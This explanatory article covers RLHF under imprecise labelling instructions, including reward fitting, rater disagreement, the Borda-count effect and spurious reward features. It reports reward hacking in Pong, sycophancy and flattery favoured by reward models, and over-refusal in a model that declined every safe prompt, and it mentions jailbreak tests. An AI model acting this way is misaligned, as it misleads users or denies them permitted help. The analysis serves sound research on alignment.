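# Safety of reinforcement learning from human preferences when the instructions are imprecise

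## How does training on human preferences work, and where do the instructions come in?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of which of its answers are better. It suits goals that nobody can write down as a formula, such as being helpful without being dangerous. Developers pay people to compare the model's answers, fit a second model that predicts those people's choices, and then adjust the language model until its answers score well on the second model. The people making the comparisons, called raters, annotators or labellers, work from written labelling instructions. These instructions can't cover every case, and they often don't say what a safe answer is. Where the instructions don't settle the question, raters use their own judgement, and the resulting data doesn't distinguish these guesses from their other choices.

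The method came out of robotics and video games, where *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) used people's choices between pairs of short video clips to train simulated robots and Atari-playing programs. Others then tried it on narrower text tasks such as summarising. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) applied it to GPT-3, OpenAI's text-predicting model, across the range of tasks customers gave it, and called the result InstructGPT. OpenAI trained the first ChatGPT by the same methods, according to Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025).

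### From text predictor to assistant

In pretraining, the first stage, a model reads a very large amount of text and learns to predict the next token, which is a word or piece of a word. The resulting base model does little except continue text. Lambert gives the example of a large base model prompted with "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It names George W. Bush, then continues with state governors, executive orders and a note about the calendar. An open model that has been through RLHF and related training answers the same prompt in two sentences.

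The next stage is supervised fine-tuning, in which people write example answers and the model trains on predicting them. For InstructGPT, about 40 contractors supplied the examples, and the training set held about 13,000 prompts. This stage teaches the model to answer a question instead of continuing its text. However, an example shows one good answer and doesn't show which other answers are worse.

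The fine-tuned model writes several answers to the same prompt, and a rater ranks them. Ouyang and colleagues collected rankings on 33,000 prompts, with four to nine answers each; a ranking of nine answers yields 36 pairs. To save money, they had most comparisons judged by only one contractor each. Raters compare answers instead of scoring them individually because Christiano and colleagues found in 2017 that people gave consistent comparisons much more easily than consistent scores.

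From these records (the preference data) developers fit a reward model. It is usually a language model with its last layer replaced, so that it reads a prompt and an answer and puts out a single number, r. The link between the numbers and the raters' choices is the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

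Suppose answer A scores 2 and answer B scores 1. The difference is 1, and the sigmoid of 1 is about 0.73, so the predicted chance that a rater picks A is about 73%. Scores of 12 and 11 would give the same prediction, because only the difference counts. A difference of 3 gives about 95%, and equal scores give even odds. Elo ratings in chess work on the same principle, using the gap between two players' ratings to estimate who will win.

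Fitting adjusts the reward model to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. Each record contributes a loss of −log sigmoid(r(chosen) − r(rejected)). In the example, the loss is 0.31 if the rater chose A and 1.31 if the rater chose B, so surprising choices change the scores more. The formula uses a single scale for all raters. If 73 raters in 100 prefer A, the best-fitting gap is 1, whether the other 27 made mistakes or interpreted the instructions differently. Christiano and colleagues went further in treating disagreement as error by assuming a 10% chance that a rater answers at random.

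Reinforcement learning is the last stage. The language model, now called the policy, writes answers to fresh prompts (31,000 of them for InstructGPT, with no human labels). The reward model scores the answers, and an algorithm shifts the policy so that high-scoring answers become more probable. Developers do not let it chase the score without restraint. The usual objective is to maximise

E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

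Here x is a prompt, y is an answer drawn from the policy π, and π₀ is the model before this stage. E[r(x, y)] is the average reward. KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the policy has moved from π₀. It is the logarithm of the ratio of an answer's probability under π to its probability under π₀, averaged over answers drawn from π. The number β sets how heavily that movement is penalised. Ouyang and colleagues used 0.02, at which an answer that has become ten times as probable loses about 0.046 points of reward. They added the penalty because the reward model is only an estimate, and a policy that moves far enough from π₀ will produce answers that the reward model overrates. Optimisation pressure is how far training pushes the policy towards high reward, and a smaller β permits more of it. Some developers skip the separate reward model and train directly on the pairs, a method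 called direct preference optimisation, but the preference data serves the same purpose there.

The training method worked by the raters' own standards. Ouyang and colleagues' raters preferred answers from an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to answers from the original GPT-3, which has 175 billion.

### Where a human instruction enters

Instructions most obviously come in when defining "better". The contractors in 2017 were told to "select the one in which better things happen" and were given a sentence or two of guidance for each robot or game. The guidance for a four-legged robot put standing upright first. Apparently because of this, the robot trained on human choices clearly outperformed one trained on choices computed from the task's true score.

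A chatbot needs a longer guide, and the guide has more gaps. Ouyang and colleagues had raters put helpfulness above truthfulness and harmlessness when labelling InstructGPT's training data. For the final evaluation, they put truthfulness and harmlessness first because they cared more about them. Raters in that evaluation should still prefer an answer that is much more helpful and only slightly less truthful or harmless, unless the task is in a "high stakes domain" such as medicine or law. Ouyang and colleagues don't define "much" or "slightly", and they end the instructions by telling raters to use their best judgement, which leaves the thresholds to rater discretion.

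Even a clear instruction to raters can produce unwanted behaviour. For example, InstructGPT was asked what happens when a cannonball hits a pumpkin at high speed, and its answer was that there was no way to predict the result accurately. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that this was partly because they had told raters to reward epistemic humility. Raters may have favoured answers that hedge, and the reward model may then have learned to reward hedging.

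The choice of prompts also acts as an instruction, though raters don't see it as one. InstructGPT's prompts came mostly from customers trying out OpenAI's models, and OpenAI told raters to skip a prompt when the task was very unclear, so the most ambiguous prompts tended to drop out before anyone judged them. In a later OpenAI project, *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024) used an automatic filter to find requests for unsafe content and mixed in safe requests that were close to the line, such as classifying a hateful text. Changing the ratio of requests the model should refuse to requests it should answer shifted the trade-off between the trained model's safety and its willingness to help.

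Someone must also choose which answers raters compare. Mu and colleagues asked experienced annotators to generate four answers to each prompt, as diverse as possible, and rate them. The instructions did not specify how many safe prompts should have a refusal among the four. Only a third of the data for safe prompts contained a refusal marked as bad, and refusals appeared as good examples three times as often as bad ones. The first model trained on this data refused every safe prompt in the evaluation set, although the safety data made up only about 1% of the reward model's training data. This could happen even if raters judged every answer correctly. The researchers fixed the data by hand, replacing one of the weaker answers to each safe prompt with a refusal, and retrained the model.

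Mu and colleagues' annotators rated answers from 1 to 7. A perfect refusal of an unsafe request earned 7, a long-winded one less, and an answer with forbidden content 1. Such ratings are usually reduced to a record of which of two answers was preferred. Lambert describes an early system that collected eight degrees of preference, which its developers still reduced to a binary choice before training the reward model. This reduction discards the strength of the preference, so a slight preference for A is recorded the same way as a strong one. Treatment of ties also varies. A 2017 study counted a tie as half a preference for each clip, while Ouyang and colleagues dropped ties from the reward model's training data.

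This training may draw on a written policy. Mu and colleagues used a content policy, which sorts requests into categories, and a behaviour policy, which assigns each category a firm refusal, a gentler one (for example, when someone mentions self-harm) or a full answer. Such a policy is one form of specification, a developer's written statement of how its model should behave. But developers give much of their guidance outside such documents. Ouyang and colleagues answered raters' questions about edge cases in a shared chat room and rewrote their instructions during the project.

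### What exactly is unclear

"Imprecise instructions" can refer to different problems, and a cure for one may do nothing for the others.

The instructions to raters may be incomplete. When Mu and colleagues had annotators rank answers to messages about self-harm, some favoured answers that gave the number of a US suicide hotline, which is no use to someone in another country. A sentence in the instructions would presumably have prevented this.

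Even when the instructions are good, the feedback contains little information. A rater may pick the answer with the hotline number because of the number, the warm tone or the brevity, but the record shows only the choice. Lambert points out that "chosen" means better than the alternative shown, and both answers may be wrong. User ratings contain even less information. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) treats a thumbs-down in ChatGPT as a useful sign that something went wrong, but the rating doesn't identify the problem.

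Finally, the user's request may be unclear. A question about the lethal dose of a common medicine could come from a nurse or from a person in danger. This request is dual-use, meaning it has both legitimate and harmful uses, and its wording does not show which one the user intends. Better instructions can explain how to treat such a question, but raters still will not know who asked it. Ouyang and colleagues initially asked raters to mark potentially harmful answers, but stopped because this required too much speculation about how people would use the text.

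### Names for what goes wrong

Reward misspecification is a difference between the behavior that earns high reward and the behavior the developers intended. Christiano and colleagues saw a simple case in Pong. When they fitted the reward only to comparisons from the start of training, the program sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, and played endless rallies. Reward hacking is exploiting a misspecified reward to earn high reward instead of doing what the developers intended.

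The other terms describe behaviour. Over-refusal is declining a request that the model should answer under the developer's policy. A standard test question is "How can I kill a Python process?", which is about stopping a computer program. Sycophancy is putting agreement with the user, or flattery, ahead of accuracy or sound judgement. Unsafe generalisation is harmful behaviour that occurs in situations unlike those in training and is caused by what the training rewarded.

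### The mixture in 2026

RLHF is now one of several kinds of reinforcement learning used to train language models. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) divides them by the source of the reward: human feedback, automatic checks or rubrics. An automatic check is a program that tests whether a mathematical answer matches or a piece of code passes its tests. It gives the same answer the same score every time and takes very little computation. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a learned reward model, by contrast, as an approximation with flaws that the policy can exploit. But automatic checks mostly can't measure open-ended helpfulness, or much of what people mean by safety.

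Rubrics partly fill the gap. For each prompt, a person or a model writes a list of weighted criteria, with positive weights for what the answer should contain and negative weights for what it should avoid. A grader model, a language model that scores another model's answers against written rules, judges each criterion. Training then uses the combined score, which *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still describes as a proxy for quality. Mu and colleagues' rule-based rewards were an earlier scheme of this type for safety.

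Developers combine these sources freely. OpenAI describes a weighted set of reward signals that cover correctness, helpfulness, agreement with its published specification, safety and whether users like the answer. Several recent models, including Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4, were made by training separate specialist models, largely by reinforcement learning, and then distilling them into one. Other developers collect no new human judgements. The open recipe *Rufus-Air* (2026) uses an existing public reward model for its RLHF stage and takes only the prompts from a well-known set of human comparisons. Developers who reuse a reward model this way inherit the influence of whatever instructions shaped its training data, though they had no say in those instructions.

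The public does not know how much of the preference data behind the latest models comes from people and how much from other models. Lambert adds that, as of 2026, no open model has come with its full human preference data and an account of how its developers collected it.

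## Why do raters disagree about which answer is safer?

Two trained raters who compare the same pair of answers often pick different ones. Ouyang and colleagues report that InstructGPT's raters agreed with each other about 73% of the time, compared with about half the time if they had chosen at random. That figure is weak evidence about safety, because most of the prompts asked for things like stories, ideas or rewritten text, and harmful answers were rare. On safety questions, raters also have to decide what counts as harm.

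### Three sources of disagreement

*Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (Oesterling, Ren et al., 2026) separates three reasons why people label the same answer differently. Some raters misunderstand the task, for example by judging the whole conversation when they were told to judge only the model's answer. Sometimes the policy is ambiguous. A ban on "offensive language" doesn't specify whether a teacher's handout may quote some. Other raters understand both the task and the policy but hold different values.

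The remedy depends on why raters disagree. If they misunderstood the instructions, better training and spot checks can correct that. If a sentence in the instructions is ambiguous, training and checks won't help, and someone has to rewrite it. If raters' values differ, clearer wording won't make them agree, so the developer has to decide whose view the model should follow or how to accommodate several.

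Developers usually settle disagreements by majority vote, which hides the cause. Suppose a user says the Earth is flat, the model politely changes the subject, and three of five raters mark its answer unsafe. Those three may have judged the user's claim instead of the answer, read the policy as requiring a correction, or believed that leaving a falsehood uncorrected is harmful. In each case, the dataset records only "unsafe", without the raters' reasons or the two dissenting votes.

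Ambiguity and values are hard to separate in practice. Oesterling and colleagues cite a principle that asks for answers encouraging "freedom, equality, and a sense of brotherhood". Anyone who makes that wording precise must choose between competing ideas of equality.

Raters often fill gaps in the instructions from habit, as did those who favoured a US suicide hotline number. If most raters share a habit, the majority label will reflect it. Mu and colleagues describe weekly audits of a sample of labels to look for gaps in the instructions. After asking raters for "diverse" answers, they found that they had to explain what "diverse" meant and give examples. Even after correcting the instructions, developers may have to discard existing labels or collect them again.

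Developers can also change the standard that raters apply. OpenAI put helpfulness first when training InstructGPT but not when evaluating it, so the same rater could reverse a judgement without changing their mind. Ouyang and colleagues wrote that putting anything above helpfulness during training would have required difficult design decisions, which they left to future work. *Decoding Alignment* (2025), a survey of how developers choose and apply values, found no mention of how OpenAI ranked its objectives for GPT-4 or its follow-up work.

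### Inferring raters' rules from their labels

Developers could ask raters to explain each choice, but this is expensive, and people often can't report accurately how they reached a decision. Oesterling and colleagues instead infer each rater's rules from the labels alone. They use language models to list concepts that might matter for safety, such as mentions of ammunition or of a particular drug. Software then marks which concepts occur in each text. Finally, they fit a simple model that predicts one rater's labels from those marks.

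One version of the model is a list of rules, each combining a few concepts. It predicts that the rater will call a text unsafe if the text contains every concept in at least one rule, and safe otherwise. The other version adds up non-negative weights for the concepts present in the text. Every rater's model uses the same concepts, so the researchers can compare two raters by listing the rules that only one of them seems to follow.

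The researchers tested the method mainly on labels from five language models, using two public safety datasets. The fitted models correctly predicted between 71% and 80-odd percent of these labels, and up to 91% of the original human labels in one dataset. But accuracy can look good when most texts are safe, and on the second dataset the rule lists caught only about 50% to 60% of the texts that the annotator had called unsafe. The method did better in a controlled test, in which the researchers told one artificial annotator to treat weapons as safe and another to treat drugs as safe, and the fitted models recovered the difference. The researchers also edited unsafe texts to remove the concepts that the fitted model relied on. In most cases the annotator's new label matched the model's prediction, although some of the edits only added a disclaimer.

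Oesterling and colleagues then studied human raters using DICES, a dataset of 350 conversations in which users try to provoke a chatbot. The same 123 people rated every conversation, and safety experts supplied a reference label for each. The researchers compared each person's rules with rules fitted to the expert labels. Some people marked an answer unsafe because the user had said something harmful, even when the chatbot had responded safely. Others objected when the chatbot changed the subject without refusing or correcting the user. Others objected to follow-up questions, which can invite the user to continue with a harmful topic. The experts had labelled such deflections and questions safe, but Oesterling and colleagues think the policy was unclear about both.

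They also fitted models to the majority label within each demographic group. Unlike older raters, millennials tended to call an answer unsafe if it responded kindly to a false claim and then changed the subject. One chatbot did this with a flat-Earther by asking, "Have you seen Mount Everest?" When a chatbot suggested tea for a cough, raters with a college education called the answer unsafe, while raters with no more than a high school education called it safe. Most groups had rules that identified answers the group considered unsafe but the overall majority considered safe.

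The method shows what raters object to but not why, so the researchers have to infer the reason. Oesterling and colleagues classed the disagreement as ambiguity when individual raters objected to a change of subject, but as a difference in values when Millennials objected to it more than older raters did. The labels alone can't show which explanation is right. The researchers also suggest adding each group's distinctive rules to the majority's, so the combined model flags anything any group finds harmful. Because rules can only make a text count as unsafe, this would always make the policy stricter and would give no weight to a group that found the majority too cautious.

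### How much the principles leave open

*AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (Buyl, Khalaf et al., 2025) measures how often a list of principles leaves the choice to the rater. It compares this discretion to that of judges, who also apply general principles to particular cases, but whose decisions others can review.

They took 21 principles, including "be helpful", "avoid harm" and "avoid professional advice". For each principle separately, they asked GPT-4o which of two answers followed it better, and allowed it to choose neither. Each pair of answers then falls into one of these classes:

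- Consensus: at least one principle favours an answer, and none favours the other.
- Conflict: at least two principles favour different answers.
- Indifference: no principle favours either answer.

When principles conflict, the rater has to decide which one matters more. If no principle favors either answer, the rater can choose for any reason.

Buyl and colleagues applied this to two public datasets of human preferences. They used 2,354 test pairs from the harmlessness part of Anthropic's hh-rlhf and about 16,400 pairs from Peking University's PKU-SafeRLHF. The principles conflicted in 15–20% of pairs, and the rest were cases of consensus or indifference. Raters therefore needed discretion in at least 15–20% of comparisons, and in more if cases of indifference are counted.

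In one of the conflicts in hh-rlhf, a user wants to invent work experience for a résumé. One answer asks whether the résumé is bad because the user hasn't done the things it claims, and the other offers to help fix the résumé. The rater chose the question. GPT-4o judged that the question better followed "avoid professional advice" and "prioritize common good", while the offer of help better followed "be helpful" and "be non-threatening".

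Raters sometimes chose against a consensus too, in 28.9% of consensus cases in hh-rlhf and 14.4% in PKU-SafeRLHF. PKU-SafeRLHF also has separate labels for safety and helpfulness, where the rates were 14.0% and 20.0%. It is too strong to call such choices arbitrary, as Buyl and colleagues do, because the raters were not working from these 21 principles. Anthropic had largely let its raters use their own intuitions about what was helpful or harmful. A "consensus" may also consist of one principle, with the other 20 indifferent, and a rater may have had a good reason that isn't on the list. The consensus also depends on GPT-4o's judgement. GPT-4o went against it less than 1% of the time when acting as a rater, but the consensus came from its own answers. The 28.9% therefore includes careless choices, sensible ones, and disagreements about what a principle means.

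*Principles Do Not Apply Themselves* (Razeghi, 2026) draws on hermeneutics, the philosophical study of interpretation, to explain why a longer list of principles wouldn't remove the problem. A principle doesn't determine which facts of a case matter or how much weight it has against other principles. Someone has to make that judgement, whether in the instructions, in a tie-breaking rule or when combining labels, and nobody can reconstruct it from the labels alone.

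Buyl and colleagues could still estimate the raters' overall priorities by counting how often raters sided with each principle when two conflicted. They turned the counts into a ranking with the same kind of formula that reward models use. In hh-rlhf, rejecting conspiracy theories, avoiding racism and sexism, and rejecting cruelty ranked near the top. Being helpful, being obedient and protecting free speech ranked near the bottom, as one would expect in data about harmlessness. Raters sometimes sided against even the highest-ranked principles.

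The wording of the question affects how raters prioritize principles. In PKU-SafeRLHF, the ranking of principles derived from raters' general preferences put 32% of pairs in the opposite order to the ranking derived from their safety labels, and 26% in the opposite order to the ranking derived from their helpfulness labels.

Buyl and colleagues used the same measure to test whether models reproduce raters' priorities. Two identical rankings score 0%, opposite rankings score 100%, and unrelated rankings would average about 50%.

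| Compared with the raters' general preferences | hh-rlhf | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model, Llama 3 8B | 14% | 16% |
| Reward model, Mistral 7B | 21% | 16% |
| Llama 3 8B before RLHF | 69% | 51% |
| Llama 3 8B after RLHF | 71% | 52% |
| Mistral 7B before RLHF | 39% | 42% |
| Mistral 7B after RLHF | 44% | 48% |
| GPT-4o | 35% | 25% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 37% | 22% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 53% | 16% |

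The reward models' priorities came fairly close to the raters', but RLHF did not bring either language model's priorities closer. Buyl and colleagues conclude that RLHF may not be enough to pass raters' priorities on to the trained model. Their test supports this only weakly, because they asked each language model which of two answers was better and did not examine the answers it wrote itself. A model might write answers that follow the raters' priorities and still be bad at comparing other models' answers. The small models were also bad at comparing answers before RLHF, when Llama went against the consensus in 66% of cases in hh-rlhf and 48% in PKU-SafeRLHF.

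### Experts disagree too

In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) tested whether experts give consistent labels. Three certified psychiatrists scored 360 answers from four language models to invented messages about problems such as suicidal thoughts, psychosis and addiction. After a 90-minute session in which they practised and discussed their differences, they rated the answers on eight qualities, using five-point scales with a written description of each score.

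Jafari and colleagues measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, which estimates how much of the variation in scores comes from real differences between the answers rather than from differences between raters or error. It ranged from 0.087 to 0.295 across the eight qualities and was 0.269 overall. By a common convention, values below 0.40 are poor. Raters disagreed most about answers that risked reinforcing hallucinations or supporting suicidal thoughts and least about answers on ADHD, but the gap was modest, about 0.14 points on the five-point scale.

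Raters agreed least on "boundaries", meaning how clearly an answer acknowledged the limits of an AI system. A second measure of agreement, Krippendorff's alpha, was −0.203, which means that scores for the same answer differed more than scores drawn at random from the whole set would have. One psychiatrist gave 332 of the 360 answers a 2, including 163 of the 170 answers that another psychiatrist gave a 4.

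The raters explained their scores in interviews. The stricter psychiatrist gave high marks only to answers that reminded the user they were talking to an AI and not a professional, because the model can't know how isolated a user is or whom else they can consult. The more lenient one was satisfied if an answer suggested professional help and didn't claim to be therapy. The third, who cared most about whether the user would seek help, pointed out that each rater had to imagine the user and might picture a different person.

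These statistics probably overstate how much the psychiatrists would disagree in RLHF. If one rater scores every answer one point lower than a colleague does, the intraclass correlation falls, but both raters still prefer the same answers. The dispute over boundaries would remain, because the stricter psychiatrist would have seen no difference between most pairs of answers, while the lenient one would often have seen a difference.

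### Would more raters average the disagreement away?

Some of the disagreement is probably noise, which developers could reduce by hiring more raters and averaging their judgements. Ouyang and colleagues trained reward models on the choices of four-fifths of their raters and tested them on the rest. The models predicted the choices of these other raters 69.6% of the time, compared with 72.4% for the raters they had trained on. The drop should have been larger if each rater had followed a very different standard.

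Averaging does make scores more stable. If a single rater's reliability is r, the reliability of an average over k similar raters is

kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

The psychiatrists' overall reliability is 0.269 for a single rater. Averaging three raters' scores raises it to 0.525, which matches the figure Jafari and colleagues report. Averaging nine would raise it to about 0.77, which counts as excellent by the same convention. For boundaries, reaching 0.75 would take 32 psychiatrists.

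However, a stable average can still be the wrong target. When one psychiatrist gives an answer a 4 because it refers the user to a professional and another gives it a 2 because it lacks a reminder, the average is 3, which reflects neither psychiatrist's view. Adding more psychiatrists divided in the same way would only make the estimate of 3 more precise, and adding more of the stricter kind would lower it. Averaging removes errors that are equally likely in either direction, but the more lenient psychiatrist scored higher than the stricter one in 52% of ratings and lower in only 15%. Averaging also can't correct a mistake that most raters share, such as recommending a US hotline to everyone. Most of InstructGPT's data has one judgement per comparison, so the averaging happens inside the reward model, where nobody sees the disagreement.

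A developer could instead use the instructions to require an explicit reminder, or to state that a referral is enough. Both psychiatrists could then apply the rule, even if one of them thought it was mistaken. Jafari and colleagues are wary of pushing experts to agree, because the experts' labels might then reflect group conformity instead of independent judgement. That is a problem if the developer wants to learn what experts think. If the developer has already chosen a policy and wants raters to apply it, conformity is the aim, but the developer is then responsible for having chosen one clinical standard over another.

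It is unclear how much of the psychiatrists' disagreement was noise. Only three took part, all trained in the United States, and each scored every answer once, so the study doesn't show how often they would have contradicted themselves. Jafari and colleagues cite a review which found that most major RLHF papers don't even report how often their raters agreed.

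## What does a reward model learn from raters who read the instructions differently?

When raters choose differently because they read an instruction differently, the reward model receives their choices but not how they read the instruction. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a rater's choice but isn't part of the reward model's input, such as the rater's identity, income or objective. One of their examples is raters who pursue different objectives because they interpret the labelling instructions differently, without anyone recording it.

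A rater values answer a at u(a, z), where z is the hidden context, such as how the rater read the instructions. The reward model has to give each answer one score that doesn't depend on z, so fitting it merges the different readings. The rule for merging them follows from the Bradley-Terry formula, and developers rarely choose it.

### The voting rule inside the reward model

Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that the fitted reward ranks answers by their Borda count, a score used in voting. An answer's Borda count is the chance that a randomly chosen rater prefers it to a randomly chosen alternative.

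The theorem assumes unlimited comparisons, pairs of answers drawn uniformly at random, and a reward model that can give any answer any score. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, a survey by Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), relaxes the second assumption by letting the answers come from any distribution, but the Borda count then depends on that distribution.

The best-fitting scores rank answers in the same order as their win rates. At the best fit, a small change to an answer's score can't improve the predictions, so the answer's average predicted chance of winning must equal the share of comparisons it actually wins. A higher score always means a higher average predicted chance, so it also means a higher win rate.

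The ranking doesn't depend on how much each rater values an answer. It is still sure to match the ranking by average value in one case, when hidden context shifts each answer's value by an independent random amount from the same distribution. Careless slips might behave like that, but a different reading of an instruction doesn't, because it raises the value of some answers and lowers the value of others.

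### A medication question with three answers

Suppose a user asks how much of a medicine is dangerous, and the labelling instructions are to "avoid harm". The model can refuse (R), give general guidance (G) or answer in full detail (F). Sixty percent of the raters take "avoid harm" to mean preventing misuse, and the other forty percent take it to mean keeping the user informed.

| Answer | Value to the 60% | Value to the 40% | Average value | Borda count | Fitted reward |
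|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R: refuse | 1 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.6 | +0.27 |
| G: general guidance | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0 |
| F: full detail | 0 | 1 | 0.4 | 0.4 | −0.27 |

Each rater picks the answer they value more. R gets 60% of the votes against G and 60% against F, so its Borda count, which is its average vote share, is 0.6. G gets 40% against R and 60% against F, so its Borda count is 0.5. F gets 40% against each, so its Borda count is 0.4.

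If we set G's reward to 0, R's reward is some number t and F's is −t, because the votes are symmetrical. R's average predicted chance of winning must equal 0.6, so sigmoid(t) + sigmoid(2t) = 1.2, and t is about 0.27. The reward model then predicts that R beats G 57% of the time and beats F 63% of the time. The true rate is 60% in both cases, which is the average of the two predictions.

The reward model has learned to prefer refusal (R), although both groups were nearly satisfied with G and 40% of raters thought refusal was worthless. G ranks lower because votes don't record how strongly a rater prefers one response to another. The 40% prefer F to G by only 0.1 and G to R by 0.9, but both preferences count the same.

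A better algorithm couldn't recover the average values from these votes. If both groups valued G at 0.1 instead of 0.9, every rater would still make the same choices, but R would have the highest average value. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove more generally that no method using only such comparisons can always rank answers by average value. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) extends this result to raters who choose with some randomness.

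Borda count can favour the middle as well as the extremes. Halpern and colleagues say it tends to pick compromise answers, and Shirali and colleagues give an example with summaries. One group of raters strongly favours long summaries, an equally large group strongly favours short ones, and a third slightly prefers medium ones. Medium wins, although long and short both have a higher average value. Since the error can go in either direction, developers can't correct it by always moving towards the middle.

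Average value isn't obviously the right target either. Using it assumes a 0.9 from one rater means the same as a 0.9 from another, and it gives more influence to people with extreme views, which Siththaranjan and colleagues warn could be dangerous. If the developer meant "avoid harm" in the first sense, then the 40% misread the instruction and refusal was the intended answer. The Borda count would be right here only by luck, because it would favour full detail if the percentages were reversed.

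Raters who understand the rule can also exploit it. Suppose the 40% pretend to prefer G to F. G then wins every comparison with F, which raises G's Borda count to 0.7 and puts it ahead of R. By misreporting one preference, these raters get G, which they value at 0.9, instead of R, which they value at 0.

### How far the theorem applies in practice

Real training departs from the theorem's conditions, often in ways that add errors. For example, majority voting would remove the 40% from the medication data, so R would appear to be everyone's favourite.

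The choice of answers to compare also affects the result. Shirali and colleagues imagine two equally large groups of raters. One group values three answers at 6, 1 and 4, and the other values them at 3, 9 and 4. The second answer has the highest average value. Direct preference optimisation ranks the second answer first when the third makes up 2% of the sampled alternatives, but ranks the first answer above the second when the third makes up 4%. The raters' values are the same in both cases, and even unlimited data wouldn't correct the ranking. Language models tend to produce many wordings of the same answer. Halpern and colleagues explain that each near-duplicate counts as another alternative and can change the rewards of the other answers.

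A real reward model also can't adjust each answer's score independently, because it computes all the scores from the same parameters. Halpern and colleagues cite a proof that a linear reward model can rank one answer below another even when every rater preferred the first.

Siththaranjan and colleagues looked for the effect of hidden context in Anthropic's hh-rlhf dataset. Raters chose the more helpful answer for one half of the data and the less harmful answer for the other. The researchers tested reward models on jailbreaks, which are prompts written to trick a model into giving a harmful answer. A reward model trained on the helpfulness half scored the harmful answer higher for 52.4% of the prompts. One trained on the harmlessness half did so for 3.7%, but its accuracy on helpfulness was no better than chance. The model trained on both halves scored the harmful answer higher for 25.1%.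 Almost any blend of the two halves would probably give a figure in between, so this result doesn't confirm Borda count in particular. It does show a drawback of merging two standards without recording which one applied. As a remedy, the researchers propose a reward model that outputs a range of scores instead of one.

In *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, Xing (2026) tested whether any single scale of scores could explain the votes on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two chatbots. Xing rejected that hypothesis at the 1% significance level, using 15,001 votes on 32 models. The misfit was only 0.0034 bits of information per comparison, but a misfit this small can still matter. In the medication example it is also about 0.003 bits, and the reward is still higher for refusal than for the answer that both groups could accept.

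### Several rewards fit the same comparisons

Even if every rater read the instructions the same way, their comparisons wouldn't determine a unique reward. The most harmless ambiguity is that adding the same constant to the score of every answer to a prompt doesn't change which answer scores higher. This matters mainly when developers combine reward models with different constants.

The raters' choices leave a more serious ambiguity about how to score answers unlike those they compared. One reward model might learn from the medication data to reward refusal whenever a question mentions a dose, and another to reward it whenever a question mentions danger. Both could fit the raters' choices equally well but score a refusal differently when a nurse asks a routine question about dosing.

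*Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) measured how much such models diverge. The researchers pretrained five copies of a language model that differed only in their random seeds, then fine-tuned each copy five times to get 25 reward models for each task. At the largest size, 3 billion parameters, the models for chatbot helpfulness predicted 69.2% of held-out human choices, with a standard deviation of only 0.6 points. But when the reward models picked the best of 16 answers, two models from different pretraining runs chose different answers more than half the time. Some of those answers may have been equally good, but models from other pretraining runs gave the chosen answers significantly lower scores than the model that had chosen them did, and this gap persisted in larger models.

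These were small models by current standards. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) later found that ten reward models trained on the same data also gave the same answers substantially different scores, and constant offsets couldn't explain the differences.

Xing describes a third ambiguity, which comes from the raters' limited attention. In this model, the log-odds that a rater picks A over B are

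d + a · (V(A) − V(B))

V is the value the rater would assign after careful thought, a is how much attention the rater pays to the difference, and d is a habit that favours one answer regardless of its value, such as a taste for short answers. If raters split evenly between two answers, the answers may be equally good, or one may contain a wrong dose that nobody noticed, so that a is close to 0. In either case, the reward model would give both answers the same score. Xing proves that comparisons alone can't separate value, attention and habit, since for any set of values some pattern of habits would produce the same votes.

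Uneven attention can reverse a ranking even when the majority is right about every pair. Suppose A is the best answer, B the second best and C the worst. Raters choose A over B 60% of the time and A over C 60% of the time, but C's faults are obvious beside B, so they choose B over C 88% of the time. A's Borda count (its average win rate against the other two answers) is 0.60 and B's is 0.64, so the reward model ranks B first.

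### Credit for features that accompany good answers

If good answers tend to be long, apologetic or agreeable, a reward model can predict raters' choices partly from length, apology or agreement. The model then rewards these features even in answers with no other merit.

An experiment in *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) artificially linked flattery to preference by adding the same flattering phrase to the start of 80% of the chosen answers and 20% of the rejected ones. If the additions were independent, only one answer had the phrase in about two-thirds of the pairs, and it was the chosen answer in 94% of those. A reward model that fits these data perfectly would therefore add about 2.8 points for the phrase, whatever the rest of the answer contains. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, adding 2.8 points to one of two equally scored answers raises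 its chance of being preferred from 50% to 94%.

Real preference data contain weaker versions of this pattern, and reward models can exaggerate it. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) examined length, list formatting, jargon, agreement with the user and vagueness. The trained models tended to favor these features (average correlation +0.36), while people slightly disliked them (−0.12).

The evidence on apology is weaker. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) found that signs of refusal and politeness were about as common in chosen answers as in rejected ones, and that length had only a modest effect. But an average over many kinds of prompt could hide opposite effects if raters reward refusals of harmful requests and penalise refusals of harmless ones. The pattern was much stronger in the safety data of Mu and colleagues, where most refusals were good examples. *Feedback Forensics*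 (2025) found that votes from a general chatbot arena didn't favour polite or less harmful answers, although other datasets did.

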